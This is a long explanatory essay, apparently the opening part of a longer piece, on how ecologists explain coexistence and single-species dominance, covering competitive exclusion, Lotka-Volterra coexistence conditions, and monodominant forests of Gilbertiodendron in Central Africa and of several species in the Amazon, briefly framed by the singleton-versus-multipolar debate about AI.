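# When one type takes over: single-species dominance in nature and what it suggests about competition between AI systems

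## How ecologists explain coexistence, and what would count against them

Competing species usually live side by side. A forest, lake or meadow typically holds a few abundant species and a larger number of rarer ones, although many of them need much the same light, water, nutrients or prey. Ecologists say competing types coexist when they last in the same place and each can recover after becoming rare. In some places, however, one type makes up most of what lives there, and its rivals are scarce or gone. The dominant type is often a species, but it can also be a clone, a colony, a group of related species or a metabolism (a chemical way of getting energy). A takeover is a type's rise from rarity to dominance, whether or not its rivals die out.

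Writers on AI cite such takeovers because they disagree about whether AI development will end in a singleton or a multipolar world. "Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent challenges to itself. In a multipolar world, several AI systems, or the actors who control them, hold comparable power.

Whether a takeover should surprise anyone depends on what ecologists expected beforehand. Their theory begins with a result that points towards dominance.

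### Competitive exclusion

Competitive exclusion is the loss of one competitor because another uses the shared resources better. The classic demonstration is in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), where the Russian biologist Georgii Gause described growing two single-celled pond organisms that eat bacteria, *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum*. He kept them in small tubes and replaced the liquid every day with a fresh batch containing a fixed ration of bacteria. He also removed a tenth of each tube every day to count the organisms, then discarded the sample. Grown alone on the smallest ration, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. Grown together, they were using the whole ration by the fifth day, when a tube held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. After that, neither could grow except at the other's expense, and *P. caudatum*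 dwindled until it disappeared.

The daily sampling drove the replacement. Each time Gause removed a tenth of both populations, he freed a tenth of the food. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so it replaced its own losses and took part of the other species' share. If the two had regrown equally fast, their proportions would not have changed.

Gause attributed *P. aurelia*'s win to the conditions in the tubes rather than to general superiority. The bacterium in these tubes gave off waste that held *P. caudatum* back. Without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better, so the winner depended on whether speed or tolerance mattered more. He also pointed out that a tube offers only one niche, or way of living, whereas a natural habitat offers many. If each species wins in a different niche, both remain in the area.

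In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960), the American biologist Garrett Hardin summarized the idea as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He meant that if two populations do not interbreed, live in the same territory and do the same thing there, the one that multiplies even slightly faster will eventually displace the other completely. He added that in practice one is always faster, because no two populations multiply at precisely equal rates.

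He illustrated this with an imaginary bank that has two depositors, one earning 2 percent interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to what they hold. The depositor with the better rate ends up with everything, but this takes a very long time. With interest paid yearly, the ratio between the two accounts needs about 7,000 years to double. In models of species with identical abilities, competitors also persist for a long time. For this reason, Carmel et al. (2017) modelled the speed of exclusion and not just its final outcome, treating niche overlap and similarity in competitive strength as separate influences on that speed.

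Hardin also argued that facts alone cannot refute the principle. If two apparently identical species keep living together, an ecologist will conclude that they differ in some way nobody has noticed yet. He compared this with Newton's first law, which scientists cannot test in isolation because some outside force acts on every object in the universe. They test a whole model, and when it fails they have to decide which part to change.

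The principle also cannot always predict which species will win. Hardin described more than a decade of work by Thomas Park, who kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but under some fixed conditions the winner varied from run to run. Park's group could not control the containers closely enough to get the same winner each time.

### The paradox of the plankton

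The exclusion principle makes it hard to explain why so many similar species survive together. In *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961), G. E. Hutchinson, a zoologist at Yale, examined an especially hard case, the phytoplankton, which are microscopic drifting organisms that photosynthesise in lakes and seas. They all need light, carbon dioxide, nitrogen, phosphorus and trace elements, and the open water they live in has little structure for them to divide up. Nutrient-addition experiments had shown that natural waters are strikingly short of nutrients in summer, so competition ought to be severe. Hutchinson noted that the exclusion principle would lead one to expect a single surviving species, yet many persist.

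He reasoned that the exclusion principle follows mathematically from a short list of assumptions, so if it fails in the plankton, at least one of those assumptions must be false there. The obvious one to doubt was equilibrium. The best competitor needs stable conditions for long enough to drive out the others, and weather and seasons may keep changing which species is best.

Later researchers questioned other assumptions. In *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) built a model in which any number of species can live on four resources. They showed that earlier proofs, which required at least as many resources as species, all assumed that species' growth rates respond linearly. More recently, the oceanographer Michael Behrenfeld questioned whether phytoplankton cells compete directly at all. According to the calculation behind his proposal, reported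 in Hakai Magazine, if a cell were the size of a tree's rootball, its nearest neighbour would be kilometres away. He therefore modelled plankton as communities that lose species only through chance.

These explanations differ, but several of them might contribute to the diversity of a single lake. Fluctuation, the oldest explanation, may also make a community more vulnerable to newcomers. *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities* (Hu, Barbier and colleagues, 2025) reports laboratory experiments in which communities with fluctuating abundances were more diverse than stable ones and easier for a new species to invade. Diversity alone therefore doesn't prove that a community can keep a newcomer out.

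### Two species in numbers

Ecologists make the argument precise with the Lotka-Volterra competition equations, which bear the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. For two species they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × [1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂) / K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × [1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁) / K₂]

N is the number of individuals, and dN/dt is how fast that number changes. r is the growth rate without crowding. K is the carrying capacity, the number of individuals the habitat can support when no other species competes for it. The competition coefficient a₁₂ is the effect of one individual of species 2 on the growth of species 1, compared with the effect of one more individual of species 1. If a₁₂ is 0.5, two individuals of species 2 slow the growth of species 1 as much as one more individual of species 1 does. The term in square brackets is the fraction of r that remains after crowding, and the population shrinks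 when it is negative.

To find out whether two species can coexist, ecologists test whether each can increase when rare, by adding a few of its individuals to a habitat that the other already fills. *The Invasion Criterion*, a review article, proposes this test as a common measure for all of ecology. Stable coexistence requires every species to pass, and species pass when they limit themselves more than they limit one another. For example, two species with carrying capacities of 1,000 and 800 both pass if both competition coefficients are 0.5.

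When a few individuals of species 2 arrive among 1,000 of species 1, their bracket is 1 − (0.5 × 1,000) / 800, or 0.375, so they increase at 37.5% of their full rate. When a few of species 1 arrive among 800 of species 2, their bracket is 1 − (0.5 × 800) / 1,000, or 0.6. Each species increases when rare, so neither can eliminate the other. Their numbers settle where both brackets equal zero, at 800 of species 1 and 400 of species 2.

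Stronger competition changes the result:

| Both coefficients | Species 1 when rare | Species 2 when rare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | grows at 60% of full rate | grows at 37.5% of full rate | both persist, at 800 and 400 |
| 0.9 | grows at 28% of full rate | shrinks, at 12.5% of that rate | species 1 alone, at 1,000 |
| 1.5 | shrinks, at 20% of that rate | shrinks, at 87.5% of that rate | whichever species arrives first keeps the other out |

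The bottom row shows a priority effect. Once established, each species can keep out a few newcomers, so the winner depends on when each species arrives and in what numbers. Species 1 is the better competitor. If the two have the same growth rate r and start at the same time, species 2 wins only when it begins with more than 3.5 times as many individuals. Species 2 can also win if it has a large enough head start.

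The ecologist Peter Chesson put the condition for coexistence into its now standard form in 2000. As Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, explains, it weighs two quantities against each other. One is niche overlap, ρ, which expresses how far two species limit each other as strongly as they limit themselves. The other is the ratio of their competitive abilities, κ₁/κ₂. In his model of animals that share food, κ is the food a species can gather beyond what it needs to maintain itself, divided by how sensitive its growth is to shortage. Two species coexist if

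ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

*On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms* (Song, Barabás and Saavedra, 2019) gives formulas for calculating ρ and κ₁/κ₂ from the competition equations, and traces the derivation back at least to 1975. In the example, ρ is simply the shared competition coefficient, and κ₁/κ₂ is 1,000/800, or 1.25. With coefficients of 0.5, the ratio must lie between 0.5 and 2 for the species to coexist, and it does. With 0.9, it must lie between 0.9 and about 1.11, so 1.25 is too high and species 1 excludes species 2. With 1.5, the lower limit is 1.5 and the upper limit is about 0.67, so no ratio can satisfy the condition. For this pair, coexistence gives way to exclusion at exactly 0.8, and exclusion gives way to a priority effect at exactly 1.25.

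In Chesson's food-sharing model, ρ can only range from 0 to 1. A value of 1.5 means that each species harms the other more than it harms itself, which usually requires something besides eating the same food, such as a toxin.

Competing species can coexist because they differ in what limits them or because they are closely matched in ability. The more they differ in what limits them, the less closely matched they need to be. If they overlap completely in what limits them, a species with even a tiny advantage excludes the other. If their abilities are also exactly equal, which ecologists call neutral competition, neither species tends to recover when rare, so their numbers drift until chance eliminates one.

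The condition has limits in real forests and lakes, which hold far more than two species. Song and colleagues stress that the test of growth when rare can mislead in larger communities, because a species may persist in a community it could not have entered, and a species that enters successfully may set off further extinctions. They also show that ρ and the ability ratio are rarely independent, because most changes in food supply or behaviour shift both. They recommend using the two numbers to summarise the outcome of competition and looking elsewhere for its causes.

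### What a dominated community refutes

In this theory, types coexist only when the ability ratio falls inside the range. When it falls outside, the result is dominance or a priority effect. A lake filled by one species is therefore consistent with the theory, but it refutes the stronger claim that competition inevitably lets many types persist. The claim that competition normally does so is about frequency, so dominated communities count against it in proportion to how common, large and lasting they are.

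A species can dominate without excluding its competitors. In the example with coefficients of 0.5, species 1 makes up 800 of 1,200 individuals, or two-thirds. If these were canopy trees, the stand would pass the 60% threshold that ecologists use for a single-species forest, even though species 2 would be in no danger of exclusion.

A failed prediction would count against the theory itself. For example, ecologists might measure the coefficients for two species, find the ratio well inside the range for coexistence, and then watch one species steadily eliminate the other under the same conditions. Or a species might reliably shrink in number whenever it was rare, yet persist for many generations without immigrants. Hardin's worry about circular reasoning applies when someone infers a niche difference from coexistence, but it is much weaker when someone separately measures how a species grows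 when rare.

Such measurements are scarce. Chesson calls testing these ideas in nature a vexing challenge, since data are often limited and experiments on whole communities are hard to run. This is a reason for caution about explanations of past takeovers, because it is easy to decide afterwards that the winner must have had the higher κ.

### Four routes to dominance

The most familiar way for one type to take over is by competing better. It gathers more of a shared resource, needs less of it, or suffers less when the resource runs short. Chesson adds that an invading species can also come out ahead because it left its natural enemies behind or because habitat damage has weakened the natives. For example, if pollution cut the carrying capacity of species 2 from 800 to 450 in the pair that coexisted at 800 and 400, the ability ratio would rise to 2.2, above the limit of 2. Species 1 would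 then exclude species 2 without having improved.

Priority effects are a separate route, in which the winner holds its position because it arrived early. Grainger, Letten and colleagues (2019), in *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects*, tested how often this happens among four strains of yeast that live in flower nectar. They introduced each strain into established populations of the others, in artificial nectars that differed in sugar and acidity. Of the 32 combinations of strains and nectars that they could analyse, 13 produced a priority effect, 19 ended in exclusion by the better competitor, and none produced coexistence. Fewer than half of those classifications were statistically secure, so the exact split is uncertain. The ranking of the strains never changed, and a weaker strain never invaded a stronger one. But an established weaker strain could sometimes keep a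 stronger one out, and this was more common in sugary nectar, where the strains were more evenly matched.

Predation can produce dominance in more than one way. A predator that feeds mainly on the strongest competitor raises that species' losses and lowers its κ, which may let weaker species survive. If the predator disappears, the strongest competitor can take over. Two prey species can also harm each other through a shared predator, because the more abundant one supports more predators, which then eat the scarcer one. Chesson shows that this effect works in the equations much as competition for food does, and that it can promote either coexistence or exclusion. The dominant type may also be the predator itself, which need not compete with its prey for anything. Its dominance can be brief. When Gause put the predatory microbe *Didinium* into tubes of *Paramecium*, it ate them all and then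 starved.

A type can also change its environment in ways that help it or harm its rivals. Grainger and colleagues mention plants that change the soil around them, yeasts that release toxins, and yeasts whose enzymes help their own kind digest sugar. This mechanism often overlaps with priority effects, because a few individuals may change their surroundings very little while a dense population changes them a great deal. Such a type can be hard to displace once it is abundant, yet unable to spread without help when it is rare. To explain its takeover, ecologists have to find out how it first became abundant.

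### What to ask about any takeover

How much a case of dominance proves depends on what type dominated, over what area, for how long, and whether its rivals died out.

How broadly a type is defined matters because a broad type can dominate while its members still compete with each other. If a group of related species fills a lake, those species may still coexist, in which case the lake is poor evidence that a single competitor can displace all the others.

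Whether species coexist depends on the area considered, because a species can exclude others locally while the region stays diverse. A hundred ponds with one species each could together hold a hundred species. *Eco-Evolutionary Buffering* (Wittmann and Fukami, 2018) starts from the common view that priority effects, which shut species out of particular places, raise regional diversity because different species win in different places.

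A dominant type may be about to collapse, as *Didinium* was, and a rival that looks secure may be slowly going extinct. In the worked example, suppose that species 2 could grow at a rate r of 1 per year without crowding. With coefficients of 0.9, a small remnant of it halves about every five and a half years. With coefficients of 0.81, just past the turning point, it takes about 55 years to halve, and a field study of ordinary length would probably record coexistence.

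Whether the takeover can be reversed depends on whether any rivals survive. If conditions changed so that the coefficients fell from 0.9 to below 0.8, species 2 could grow again from a few survivors, but if there were none, it could return only after individuals arrived from elsewhere.

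## Single-species forest in the Congo Basin

*Gilbertiodendron dewevrei* is a large tree of the legume family that grows from south-eastern Nigeria to the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The ecologist Terese Hart, who began studying it in the Ituri Forest of north-eastern Congo in the 1980s, described stands where it makes up more than 90% of the canopy trees. Some of these stands cover hundreds of square kilometres. A sharp boundary often separates them from mixed forest growing on similar-looking soil.

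Ecologists call a forest monodominant if one species makes up at least 60% of its canopy trees. Some studies instead count every tree above a set trunk size and use a 50% threshold, so a forest can meet one definition but not the other. Katembo, Libalah and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Stable Dominance States in the Congo Basin Forests*, counted the trees with trunks at least 10 cm thick in 30 one-hectare plots east of the Congolese city of Kisangani. No species reached 50% in any plot, and the highest share for *Gilbertiodendron* was 39%. Among trees with trunks more than 60 cm thick, though, a single species sometimes exceeded 50%.

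Monodominance can last for one generation of trees or for many. Some dominant species are pioneers. They fill a clearing quickly, but their seedlings cannot grow in their parents' shade, so other species replace them when the first generation dies. *Gilbertiodendron* seedlings can grow beneath their parents, so a stand can renew itself for as long as conditions allow, which ecologists call persistent monodominance.

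The persistent kind is much harder to explain. One common explanation of tropical diversity is that insects, seed-eaters and diseases that specialise on one species gather where it is common. Its seedlings therefore do worst near their parents, which leaves room for other species. Torti, Coley and Kursar (2001) point out in *Causes and Consequences of Monodominance in Tropical Lowland Forests* that explanations of tropical diversity either ignore monodominant forests or predict that they should not exist. Hart found that animals ate *Gilbertiodendron* seeds heavily in a year of mass fruiting, and a later survey found more damage on its young leaves than on those of any other species examined. Whatever maintains its stands must outweigh these losses.

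### Shade and litter

Torti and colleagues looked for an explanation in the conditions on the forest floor, comparing *Gilbertiodendron* stands in the Ituri with nearby mixed forest between 1995 and 1997. At five sites in each kind of forest, they measured light for six days at a time with one sensor above the canopy and two at ground level. They also sifted small animals out of the leaf litter and set out bags of resin to capture nitrogen in forms that plants can take up.

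| Measurement | *Gilbertiodendron* forest | Mixed forest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of full sunlight reaching the ground | 0.57% | 1.15% |
| Time for leaf litter to turn over | 7.1 months | 3.2 months |
| Available nitrogen, relative to mixed forest | about one-third | 1 |
| Small invertebrates in the litter samples | 2,440 | 11,492 |

The litter was nearly three times as deep in the *Gilbertiodendron* stands. Traps in the two forests caught similar amounts of falling leaves and twigs over ten weeks, so the litter was probably deeper because it rotted more slowly.

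Torti and colleagues used these measurements to propose a feedback loop. Adult trees have deep, dense crowns that darken the ground. Their litter rots slowly, so it piles up and releases nitrogen slowly. A small seed that lands on it may run out of reserves before its root reaches the soil. *Gilbertiodendron* seedlings should cope better than most, because the young trees can survive for years in deep shade and their seeds are large. Each seed has a dry weight of about 18 grams, more than that of any other shade-tolerant species then studied in the Ituri. The pods fling their seeds only a few metres beyond the parent's crown, so the survivors grow close together and, as adults, keep the ground dark for the next generation.

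If this loop operates, *Gilbertiodendron* dominates by changing its surroundings, but the evidence for the loop is uneven. Torti and colleagues measured the differences in the forest floor, but they only predicted, and did not test, that *Gilbertiodendron* seedlings outperform other species' seedlings there. Two findings support the prediction. Over ten years, *Gilbertiodendron* saplings outlived those of *Julbernardia seretii*, another tree that dominates patches of the Ituri, and in a preliminary study, a small-seeded species established poorly in *Gilbertiodendron* litter.

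Torti and colleagues filled 60 mesh bags with *Gilbertiodendron* leaves and 60 with leaves from the mixed forest, then placed half of each kind in each forest. Both kinds rotted two to three times faster in the mixed forest, and within either forest they rotted at about the same rate. Slow decay therefore seems to depend more on conditions in the *Gilbertiodendron* stand than on the leaves themselves. One possible cause is the shortage of small animals to break leaves up. The team had planned to collect bags every ten weeks for a year, but civil war ended the work after the first collection, so the two kinds of leaves could still differ in how fast they rot later on.

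The nitrogen result has a different weakness. The resin bags lay along one line in a *Gilbertiodendron* stand and one line in mixed forest, with 16 sampling points on each. Despite the many points, this compares only two strips of forest, which may have differed for reasons unrelated to the trees.

Comparing existing stands cannot show which difference came first. The canopy clearly casts the shade, but *Gilbertiodendron* may have either caused the poor nitrogen supply or taken hold where nitrogen was already scarce. Researchers could distinguish the two by removing litter and thinning the canopy in some plots, sowing several species there, and tracking which seedlings survive.

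Torti and colleagues also argued that monodominant trees around the world share a set of traits like these, but their survey of nine species supports this only loosely. Poor seed dispersal was the only trait that all nine had, and the only one on the list that they could confirm for *Cynometra alexandri*, the third dominant tree of the Ituri. The loop may explain the dominance of *Gilbertiodendron* without explaining monodominance in general.

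### Soil and root fungi

A simpler possibility is that *Gilbertiodendron* dominates wherever the soil suits it. Peh, Sonké and colleagues (2011), in *Soil Does Not Explain Monodominance in a Central African Tropical Forest*, tested this in Cameroon's Dja Faunal Reserve, about 1,000 km from the Ituri. They paired three one-hectare plots of *Gilbertiodendron* forest with three plots of mixed forest less than a kilometre away and took soil from five depths, down to two metres. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference in texture, acidity, nitrogen, phosphorus or any of the metals they could measure. With only three pairs of plots, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the nitrogen figures were almost identical, at 0.15% of the topsoil under *Gilbertiodendron* and 0.16% under mixed forest.

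This need not contradict the resin-bag results, because the two studies measured different things. Kearsley, Verbeeck and colleagues (2016) note in *Functional community structure of African monodominant Gilbertiodendron dewevrei forest* that Peh's group measured total nitrogen, which includes nitrogen in forms that plants may be unable to use. Two soils with the same total can supply plants with nitrogen at very different rates.

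Fungi could produce such a difference. *Gilbertiodendron* forms ectomycorrhizae, partnerships in which fungi sheathe the tree's roots and can draw nutrients directly from leaf litter. Most tropical trees rely instead on arbuscular fungi, which are thought to be worse at this. According to the ectomycorrhizal hypothesis, the partnership gives the dominant tree its advantage by feeding it better or by leaving fewer nutrients for its neighbours.

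Torti and Coley (1999), in *Tropical monodominance*, carried out the first explicit test by examining the roots of dominant and merely common trees in the Ituri. Two of the three dominant species, *Gilbertiodendron* and *Julbernardia*, formed ectomycorrhizae, but *Cynometra* did not. A species of *Manilkara* in the same forest also forms them but never becomes dominant. Torti and colleagues concluded that this partnership with fungi is neither necessary nor sufficient for dominance. The result reveals little about how much the fungi help *Gilbertiodendron* in particular, which may need them in combination with its large seeds and shade tolerance.

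Later work revived the idea in this narrower form. Jefferson Hall recalls in *A Question of Time* that he and the botanist David Harris were not satisfied with the earlier soil studies and wanted to try a different site and a larger scale. Their 2020 paper with colleagues, *Resource acquisition strategies facilitate Gilbertiodendron dewevrei monodominance in African lowland forests*, compared 20 *Gilbertiodendron* stands with mixed forest across 8,400 square kilometres of the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo. Calcium, magnesium and manganese were significantly scarcer under *Gilbertiodendron*. The soil there also held more carbon relative to its nitrogen and phosphorus, as would be expected if fungi were extracting those two nutrients from dead leaves and leaving the carbon. Hall and colleagues propose that this process feeds *Gilbertiodendron* and leaves neighbouring trees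 short of nutrients.

If so, the neighbours should show signs of shortage, and Kearsley and colleagues found some in leaves sampled from five plots of each forest type at Yangambi, west of Kisangani. Leaves in the *Gilbertiodendron* plots averaged 26.6 milligrams of nitrogen per gram, against 32.2 in the mixed plots. The dominant tree lowered the average in its plots, but the other species there also had less nitrogen than the mixed-forest average. However, all the *Gilbertiodendron* plots lay near streams and none of the mixed plots did, so site differences could account for part of the gap.

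The streams themselves may matter. Kearsley and colleagues found that *Gilbertiodendron* has wide water-conducting vessels and seems to do little to limit water loss, which would suit it to places with a dependable water supply. Soil and water could restrict where stands form, even if they don't explain why one species dominates them so completely.

Another suggestion is that adult trees feed their seedlings through shared fungi. *Ectomycorrhizal fungi are shared between seedlings and adults* reports that in a Cameroonian stand, 49 of the 75 kinds of fungus on the roots occurred on seedlings, medium-sized trees and large trees alike. This makes a network linking young and old trees plausible, but chemical tracers in the seedlings gave no evidence that nutrients passed through it.

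### Long periods without disturbance

All these mechanisms take a long time to make one species dominant. In 1989 the ecologists Joseph Connell and Margaret Lowman proposed that one kind of monodominance develops where major disturbances are rare. Fires, storms and clearance kill established trees and make room for other species. If they happen often enough, the strongest competitor never finishes replacing the rest. Hutchinson had made a similar argument about plankton. If Connell and Lowman are right, some mixed forests turn into *Gilbertiodendron* stands when they go long enough without a major disturbance.

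The historical evidence is compatible with this but thin. *Floristic and structural distinctness of monodominant Gilbertiodendron dewevrei forest* (Heimpel, Ahrends and colleagues, 2024) cites a pollen study that found the species has persisted for at least 2,700 years at one site in the Sangha Trinational, a group of protected areas where Cameroon, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo meet. The site had no major disturbance in that time. In the Ituri, charcoal from about 2,000 years ago includes *Julbernardia* and *Cynometra* but no *Gilbertiodendron*. Torti and colleagues took this as a sign that monodominant forests may arise and disappear regularly. But charcoal forms only from wood that burned, so *Gilbertiodendron* could have been present and left no trace. A proper test would compare how often otherwise similar forests are disturbed.

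The hypothesis concerns large disturbances, and small ones do not seem to reduce the tree's dominance. Its seedlings did well across a wide range of brightness when Hall and colleagues grew them under controlled light. Hall had also seen them thriving in full sun beside roads and in gaps. So when a big *Gilbertiodendron* falls, the light that reaches the ground can benefit its own seedlings as well as those of its rivals.

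### A boundary that moves by centimetres

If undisturbed mixed forest tends to become *Gilbertiodendron* forest, the edges of existing stands should be moving outward. Researchers can check this in the Ituri, where teams have repeatedly measured every stem at least 1 cm thick in four ten-hectare plots. *Developmental Dynamics of Gilbertiodendron dewevrei (Fabaceae) Drive Forest Structure and Biomass* (Glick, Umunay and colleagues, 2021) used three of these censuses, taken between 1994 and 2007. It divided the plots into squares 25 metres across and sorted them by *Gilbertiodendron*'s share of the trunk area. Squares moved from mixed towards *Gilbertiodendron*-dominated forest significantly more often than the reverse. Glick and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the tree's traits and partly to the forest's recovery from old fires, which fits the low-disturbance hypothesis.

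Glick, Umunay and colleagues mapped patch boundaries in the three plots that contained the species and found that they advanced by an average of 0.31 metres a year (*The spatial propagation and increasing dominance of Gilbertiodendron dewevrei (Fabaceae)*, 2023). They divided the edges of five patches into 20 sections, of which 15 moved outward. Only ten of the 20 moved by a statistically significant amount, and two of those retreated. One of the three plots had no significant movement. The method may understate the spread because it can't track a patch beyond the edge of a plot.

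At 0.31 metres a year, a boundary takes about 3,200 years to advance one kilometre. A circular stand that began with a single tree 2,000 years ago would now cover little more than one square kilometre. Stands of hundreds of square kilometres must therefore have formed in some other way, perhaps from many patches that merged, unless they spread faster in the past or are far older than the Ituri charcoal suggests. Glick and colleagues found some direct evidence of merging in one plot, where two patches were closing in on the strip of mixed forest between them.

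Katembo and colleagues suggested instead that the forest may have several stable states, each of which maintains itself once established, which would be a priority effect. In their plots, the dominant species varied independently of soil and slope, and a species that dominated the canopy tended to be abundant among the smaller trees too. But they surveyed each plot only once, so they could not have detected a boundary moving 31 cm a year.

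The Ituri censuses are more consistent with slow replacement than with a standoff. The youngest patches expanded fastest, from about 11% of their plot at the first census to 15% at the last. If *Gilbertiodendron* could hold ground only where it was already abundant, it would not be expected to spread from so small an area. This nearly shows that the species can increase when rare, but even a small patch is crowded with it at the centre, and the censuses do not show how a lone tree would fare in the middle of mixed forest.

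### What still grows under the canopy

*Gilbertiodendron*'s competitors still grow in the mixed forest next door, and many also survive inside its stands. Peh, Sonké and colleagues (2014), in *Mixed-Forest Species Establishment in a Monodominant Forest in Central Africa*, counted the trees at least 10 cm thick in the same three pairs of plots in the Dja reserve. They found 71 species in three hectares of *Gilbertiodendron* forest and 198 in three hectares of mixed forest, with 58 species in both. The loss is large, but 70 other species grew in stands where about four-fifths of the trunks were *Gilbertiodendron*. Eighteen of those species had trees at least 40 cm thick.

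Part of the gap arises because, when one species takes up most of the trunks, few are left to represent the others, and a small sample can miss rare species by chance. Heimpel and colleagues allowed for this in the Sangha Trinational by repeatedly drawing 20 trees at random from each plot. They found 8.4 species per draw in *Gilbertiodendron* forest and 15.2 in mixed forest. Richness remained lower when they left *Gilbertiodendron* out of the count, so its stands seem to exclude some species as well as reducing the numbers of others.

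Over larger areas in the Ituri, the difference is much smaller. Peh and colleagues cite counts from ten-hectare plots there that averaged 56 tree species per hectare in *Gilbertiodendron* forest and 68 in mixed forest. They suggest that the Ituri's mixed forest is less diverse, so each of its species is more numerous and has more chances to get into a *Gilbertiodendron* stand. The counts may also overstate the diversity of *Gilbertiodendron* forest. When Glick and colleagues mapped the two Ituri plots richest in *Gilbertiodendron*, its patches covered only about 66% of one and 82% of the other, so some of the species counted probably grew outside them. Individual hectares within the *Gilbertiodendron* plots had between 18 and 101 species.

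In the Dja reserve, the species that got into the stands tended to tolerate shade and have dense wood, and above all they were common in the mixed forest nearby. They averaged 4.2 trees per hectare there, against 1.1 for species absent from the stands. Some of them may therefore depend on a steady supply of seed from the mixed forest and would gradually disappear from the stands without it. Peh's group found no sign of such a decline when it returned after eight years. The stands had gained five species and lost two, and among trees other than *Gilbertiodendron*, 25 had grown past the 10 cm threshold while 15 had died. However, eight years is short enough for trees that a slow decline could easily go unnoticed.

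Some plants do better in these stands than outside them. Heimpel and colleagues combined their tree plots with 3,557 dried plant specimens from the Sangha Trinational and identified 56 plant species associated with *Gilbertiodendron* forest. The 56 include *Gilbertiodendron* itself, other trees, shrubs, herbs and climbers. Collectors have found seven more species in that area only in *Gilbertiodendron* forest, but they have at most five specimens of each, which is too few to conclude that these species grow nowhere else.

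## Single-species stands in the Amazon and Guyana

Research on *Gilbertiodendron* starts in places where one species already dominates, so it cannot show how often that happens or how many trees with the same traits never dominate. *Rarity of monodominance in hyperdiverse Amazonian forests* (ter Steege, Henkel and colleagues, 2019) addressed both questions for the Amazon with a much broader sample. It compiled tree counts from 1,946 plots of about one hectare each, which together held 5,029 species.

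### How often one species dominates

Most of the plots lacked trunk measurements, so ter Steege's team counted all trees at least 10 cm thick and used the 50% threshold for monodominance. Fifty plots (2.6%) passed this threshold, and 19 (0.98%) passed the stricter threshold of 60%. In 82% of the plots, the most common species made up no more than a fifth of the trees. Only 26 species made up at least half of the trees in any plot, and 97% of species never made up as much as a fifth.

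These are shares of plots, not of land, and botanists set up the plots for different purposes. Some wanted to study single-species stands, while others may have avoided them in favour of diverse forest. Ter Steege and colleagues believe that most did neither. Counting trees can also hide dominance. *Dicymbe corymbosa*, a canopy tree of the legume family in Guyana, sometimes accounts for less than 60% of a plot's trees but 80–90% of its trunk area, because all the largest trees belong to it. Still, even if the survey missed four out of every five monodominant plots, the true share would be only about 13%, so coexistence is clearly the normal outcome in the Amazon.

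### Testing the proposed causes

ter Steege and colleagues tested four possible causes of dominance: a long period without disturbance, traits that help a tree compete for light and space, traits that help its roots compete for nutrients, and the area of its habitat.

Connell and Lowman proposed that freedom from disturbance lets one species replace the rest. If so, dominance should be highest where pioneer trees are scarcest. All the monodominant plots had very few pioneers (under 0.8%), but the survey included few pioneer-rich plots to compare them with. When the team repeatedly drew equal numbers of plots from each level of pioneer abundance, the link between pioneers and dominance was no longer statistically significant. Pioneer counts mainly reflect recent disturbance, so this is a weak test of a hypothesis about very long periods.

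Slow-growing, shade-tolerant trees typically have large seeds and dense wood, and in an earlier computer model, heavy seeds that fall close to the parent could be enough to produce monodominance. In the plots, the trees' average seed size and wood density had little effect on how dominant the most common species was. Dominance tended to be highest at both extremes of each trait, which would be unexpected if large seeds or dense wood were the main cause.

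For four other traits, the team tested whether genera (groups of closely related species) with the trait were monodominant more often than expected by chance.

| Trait | Genera with the trait | Monodominant genera among them | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ectomycorrhiza | 10 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Root nodules that can fix nitrogen from the air | 66 | 3 | 0.46 |
| Accumulation of aluminium | 35 | 1 | 0.35 |
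| Resprouting | 5 | 2 | 0.007 |

Resprouting, or coppicing, means a tree grows new shoots from its base or roots. If the main trunk dies and one of these shoots replaces it, the tree keeps its place in the forest without starting again from seed. Of all the traits tested, only resprouting had a statistically significant link to monodominance.

The link between monodominance and resprouting rests on two genera, *Dicymbe* and *Spirotropis*. The survey covered 798 genera and classed 14 as monodominant and five as resprouting. A single genus in both groups would not have been significant, because chance alone would produce at least one about 8% of the time. The counts are also open to question, because the 26 species that made up at least half of a plot belong to 23 genera, not 14. One of those genera is *Euterpe*, a palm genus that also resprouts. Adding it would strengthen the link, but three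 genera are still very few.

### Scarce soils

Habitat predicted dominance much better than any of these traits. Ter Steege and colleagues sorted the plots into forest types by soil and flooding. Most of the Amazon is *terra firme*, ground that rivers do not flood. Floodplain forests cover about 10%, forests on white sand 4.6% and swamps 1.7%. Forest type explained 28% of the variation between plots in the share held by the most common species, while region explained only 3%. Dominance was highest on the soils that cover the least area.

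In the team's explanation, each of these soils stresses trees differently. White sand is often dry and always poor in nutrients, swamp soil holds little oxygen, and *terra firme* soil contains iron and aluminium that can be toxic. A tree that copes well with one of these conditions usually copes less well with the others, so each soil has a largely separate set of species. A scarce, scattered soil should support fewer species, because small populations die out more easily and seeds seldom arrive from other patches of the same soil. With fewer rivals, one species can more easily dominate a patch, partly through luck, even if it is not an exceptional competitor.

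However, the scarce soils also tend to be the harsh ones. Waterlogging could exclude most trees from a swamp of any size. The palm *Mauritia flexuosa* and the tree *Pachira nitida* both dominate plots in peat swamps, which probably contain the largest area of monodominant forest in the Amazon. Other researchers have attributed their dominance to waterlogging and infertile soil. The survey has too few forest types to separate the effect of area from that of harshness. A better test would compare large and small patches of the same soil.

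People are a less likely cause of this dominance, although in 201 plots the most common species was one that people have domesticated. Almost all of these were palms, which tend to dominate swamps anyway, and *Mauritia flexuosa* was already prominent in the Amazon before humans arrived.

### *Dicymbe corymbosa* in Guyana

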